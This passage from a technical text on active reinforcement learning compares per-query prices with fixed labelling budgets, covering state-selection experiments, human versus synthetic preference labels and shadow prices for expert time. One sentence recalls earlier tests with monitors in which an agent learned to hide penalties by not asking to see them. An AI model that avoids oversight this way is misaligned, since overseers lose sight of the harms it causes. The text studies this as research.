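Small errors in this conversion do little harm. If the true price is 2, an agent that uses 1 or 4 loses only 5–6% more in total. An error of a factor of eight raises the loss by 42% if the assumed price is too high and by 67% if it is too low. Setting a budget avoids the conversion but still implies a value for each query. On this loss curve, a hospital that allows 100 evaluations for 10,000 patients acts as if one evaluation were worth five recoveries.

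### Budgets that no price can reproduce

Every budget has a matching price only if each query is worth no more than the one before it. This condition fails when treatment A succeeds seven times in ten and B needs two successes to overtake it. Suppose the agent orders a batch of B's results before choosing a treatment for 120 later patients, and ignore the reward it gives up to obtain them. One result is worth 0, two are worth 2 in total and three are worth 3, so the second result adds more than the first.

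At any price above 1 per query, the agent buys no results. Just below 1, it buys three. No price makes it buy just one, because a single result couldn't change its choice. An agent that buys results one at a time may stop if the first is a failure, but it buys the first only because it might go on to buy more.

When several projects share a budget of queries, giving each project the same number can waste the whole budget. If a hospital has thirty such trials and thirty queries, one query per trial is worth nothing, while three queries in each of ten trials are worth 30 recoveries in total.

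### Which states to label in a stored dataset

Chaudhari and colleagues study the budget model for problems with several states. Their learner, unlike the agent of Krueger and colleagues, can choose any B states in its stored data. An expert supplies the reward for every entry that starts in one of those states. The budget counts states, so one "label" may require several answers if the data contain several actions from the same state.

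The learner fills in zero for every reward it hasn't seen and then runs Q-learning. In the earlier tests with monitors, an agent that counted ⊥ as zero learned to hide penalties by not asking to see them. This learner can't do that, because the labels are in place before it starts learning, but it still treats an unlabelled penalty as harmless.

The paper tests three simple ways to select states:

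- Visitation picks states at random, favouring those that occur often in the data.
- Uniform selection gives every state the same chance.
- Guided selection starts like visitation, then gradually shifts to states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value.

Three other methods first try different selections and measure the true return of the resulting policies. Brute force tries every set of B states. Sequential greedy selection adds one state at a time, choosing whichever raises the return most. An evolutionary search tests a limited number of sets and uses the results to propose better ones.

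The tests used six small problems and four simplified Atari games. Graph and Tree give rewards at every step. TwoRooms has two five-by-five rooms joined by a narrow opening, with a reward of 1 at the goal, and a variant adds six traps that give −100. FrozenLake is a slippery grid with holes, and CliffWalk is a grid beside a cliff, with a large penalty for falling off. The policy that collected the main datasets took an expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise.

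The table shows the average return in the small problems when the learner could label 30% of the states.

| Problem | Visitation | Guided | Uniform | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −463 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
| FrozenLake | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| TwoRooms with traps | −47 | −46 | −29 | 1.00 |

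The paper also reports 0.11 and −16 for guided selection in the last two problems. These figures don't change the ranking in TwoRooms but would put guided selection ahead of uniform selection in the version with traps. In most of these problems, none of the simple methods comes close to the best selection. But in CliffWalk, counting visits under the learner's current policy instead of in the data raised the return of visitation from −463 to −93. This variant labels the places the learner is about to go, probably including the edge of the cliff.

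With the best selection, labelling only 10% of states was enough for a return of 7.0 in Graph, 17.1 in Tree and the maximum of 1 in both versions of TwoRooms. This is partly because the learner fills in a reward of zero for unlabelled states, so only the few states with other rewards need a label.

Uniform selection may succeed in TwoRooms simply because the learner needs a label for at least one of two cells next to the goal. Labelling a random share p of the states would then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which gives 19%, 51%, 75%, 91% and 99% for the five budgets tested, close to the reported 26%, 53%, 72%, 91% and 99%. Chaudhari and colleagues instead attribute the success to bottleneck states, such as the opening between the rooms, which the other methods may miss. But the reward in the opening is zero, so labelling it changes nothing for this learner.

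### What the best selections had in common

Chaudhari and colleagues found that the best selections included states that kept the agent on a high-return path, starting with the goal when the budget was small. In problems with random moves, they also included states near that path, from which the agent could recover after a slip. Traps and other penalty states also received labels early, so that the learner would avoid them.

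These patterns arise partly because the learner fills in zeros for missing rewards. The paper also tests a learner that imitates the data wherever it has no label. With half the states labelled at random, this learner scored 0.04 in TwoRooms, compared with 0.72 for the learner that fills in zeros. Labelling a state with a reward of zero can help the imitating learner, because it then has a basis for choosing a different action there. Which rewards matter therefore depends on how the learner handles missing ones.

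CliffWalk is another case where no price per label can reproduce some budgets. The best selections gave returns of −96, −84, −75, −66 and −13 as the share of labelled states rose from 10% to 90% in increments of 20 percentage points. The last increase gained 53, more than the other three together. One likely reason is that every step has a penalty, but steps from unlabelled states appear to have none, so the learner may wander among those states instead of going to the goal. Among these five options, a buyer who pays the same price for every label would choose either 10% or 90%.

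Sequential greedy selection matched brute force in all six small problems. For 50 states and a budget of 25, it would test 950 selections, while brute force would test about 10¹⁴. But each test requires the true return of a policy, and the budget excludes that feedback. In the Graph problem, the larger evolutionary search made 200 such tests to choose which of 16 states to label. If the same expert had to supply those returns, labelling every state would be much less work. Such tests make more sense when the total result is easy to measure but individual rewards are not.

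The Atari-style games are a more realistic test of guided selection, which needs no trial policies. In Breakout, guided selection scored 7.1 with 15% of states labelled, 14.1 with 30% and 17.4 with 45%, compared with about 17.8 with every state labelled. The dataset had 13,731 different states, so each batch of 15% was about 2,060 labels. If the final policy then played 1,000 episodes, the second batch would add about 3.4 points per label, the third about 1.6 and the fourth about 0.1. A buyer paying 1 point per label would therefore stop at 45%.

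Using more trial policies didn't reliably beat this method. The evolutionary search tested 1,000 selections in each game. With 15% of states labelled, it scored 17.8 in Breakout but only 1.4 in Seaquest, where guided selection scored 7.3.

Labels also can't replace missing experience. When an expert played every move in the Breakout data, the learner scored only 5.6 even with every state labelled. When the expert played 30% of the moves, the data covered more than seven times as many states, and the learner scored 16.3 with 15% of them labelled. Data from completely random play covered the most states but led to a score below 1, so the data must include good play as well as variety.

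### Budgets for training language models

Recent research on language models mostly uses budgets. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compare what the same amount of money buys from people and from other models. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on preference labels, which mark the better of two answers. They estimated that a human label costs $1.30 and a synthetic example one to two cents, including the cost of generating the answers.

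The score was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference. At every shared budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic labels did at least as well as human ones. With $13,000, human labels beat the best synthetic result for helpful answers with Llama and Qwen, but not with Olmo. For summaries, human labels never matched the best synthetic result. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

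For Qwen's summaries, a small number of human labels made the model worse.

| Human labels | Estimated cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

If human labels were the only option, a sensible buyer wouldn't choose just a few hundred at any price. The lowest cost per percentage point gained is about $1,180, at 10,000 labels. Among the sizes tested, a buyer who values a percentage point at less than that does best to buy none, and one who values it at more does best to buy at least 10,000. An extra observation can be useless to a Bayesian agent, but it doesn't lower the expected value of the agent's later choices. Training on a small dataset, however, can do harm, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that it damages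 an ability the model already has.

The mix of labels also matters. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) splits budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations, which show the model a good answer, and preference labels. The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a higher share of preference labels usually helped. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

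Preference labels alone barely improved the model's performance on school mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before buying preference labels raised performance by 15–20%, because the demonstrations taught the model to answer step by step. The two kinds of data are therefore complements, like the two rewards on path B. Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the cost of a demonstration from ten times that of a preference label to a fifth of it. At most of these costs, the best use of a larger budget was still to buy some demonstrations first and then mainly preference labels.

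*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses which problems to label during reinforcement learning. The model answers each mathematics problem several times and earns a reward for a correct answer. For at most 20% of the problems, the method takes the correct answer from the dataset, which stands in for an expert. For some of the others, it uses the model's most common answer instead.

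One small classifier predicts whether this most common answer is right, and another predicts how much the correct answer would change the rewards used in training. The method requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted change, keeps the most common answer where it is predicted to be most reliable, and drops the remaining problems. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

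| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling problems at random worked no better than labelling none, because wrong answers on the unlabelled problems still misled the model. Better selection explains only part of the gain. Another version was given the exact amount each label would change the rewards, but it kept all the common answers and scored only 39.5 with the 8B model. Much of the advantage of Wang and colleagues' method therefore comes from discarding unreliable answers. Discarding them takes no extra labels, but the classifier that identifies them is trained on the correct answers the method has already obtained.

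Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that carefully choosing which answers to compare can match or beat fixed methods with as little as one-sixth of the preference labels. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study in *Labels or Preferences?* how to divide a budget between correct labels and preferences when the aim is a precise statistical estimate.

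Some studies put a price on expert time without converting it into units of reward. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), each expert has a price for answering a question that helps fine-tune a language model, and the total can't exceed the budget. Because the prices and the limit are both in money, the method can compare experts without an estimate of how much money a better model is worth.

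*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) instead minimizes the cost of labelling a dataset to a required accuracy. It sets the cost of an expert's label at 1, GPT-4o's at 0.25 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.075. Choosing between the two models for each item saved more than twice as much as using GPT-4o alone, and more than three times as much as using Claude alone. The study doesn't train a language model on the labels. None of the training studies above subtracts a price for each label from the model's score, as active reinforcement learning would.

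### Salaried experts, paid labels and hard limits

For salaried experts, a budget of hours is usually a better starting point. A hospital pays its doctors the same whether or not they evaluate one more patient, and it can't save this week's unused hours for later. A fixed price per query leaves out the cost of keeping doctors on call, because the hospital pays that cost even if the agent makes no queries.

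If those doctors have other useful work, the hospital can turn the budget into an internal price per query, without charging any money. Suppose two projects with horizons of 10,000 and 40,000 share 648 queries. At a price of 2, they would use 184 and 464 queries respectively, and their combined loss from choosing wrong arms would be about 2,590. Splitting the queries evenly would raise that loss to about 2,780. The price shifts the doctors' time to the project where another answer is worth more.

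A price per query suits an organization that buys labels one at a time and can always order more. Hourly wages can also be converted to a price per label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour. The study paid $416 for 5,000 labels, or 8.3 cents each. At that rate, the 530 labels used for active learning cost $44, compared with $316 for a full training set of 3,800. The $416 included a trial session, a pilot and a platform fee. Only costs that rise with the number of labels belong in c, so the average can overstate the price of one more label.

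A hard limit calls for a budget, as when a laboratory has 100 test kits and can't get more. A price chosen to use 100 kits on average could require more than 100 in some experiments. If each kit also has a fee, the agent should query only when the answer is worth more than the fee plus the shadow price of the limit. With n = 10,000 and a fee of 2, the 100th kit is worth about 5, so the shadow price is about 3, which is the most the laboratory should pay above the fee for one more kit. With 400 kits, the agent would use only 184, and the shadow price would be zero.
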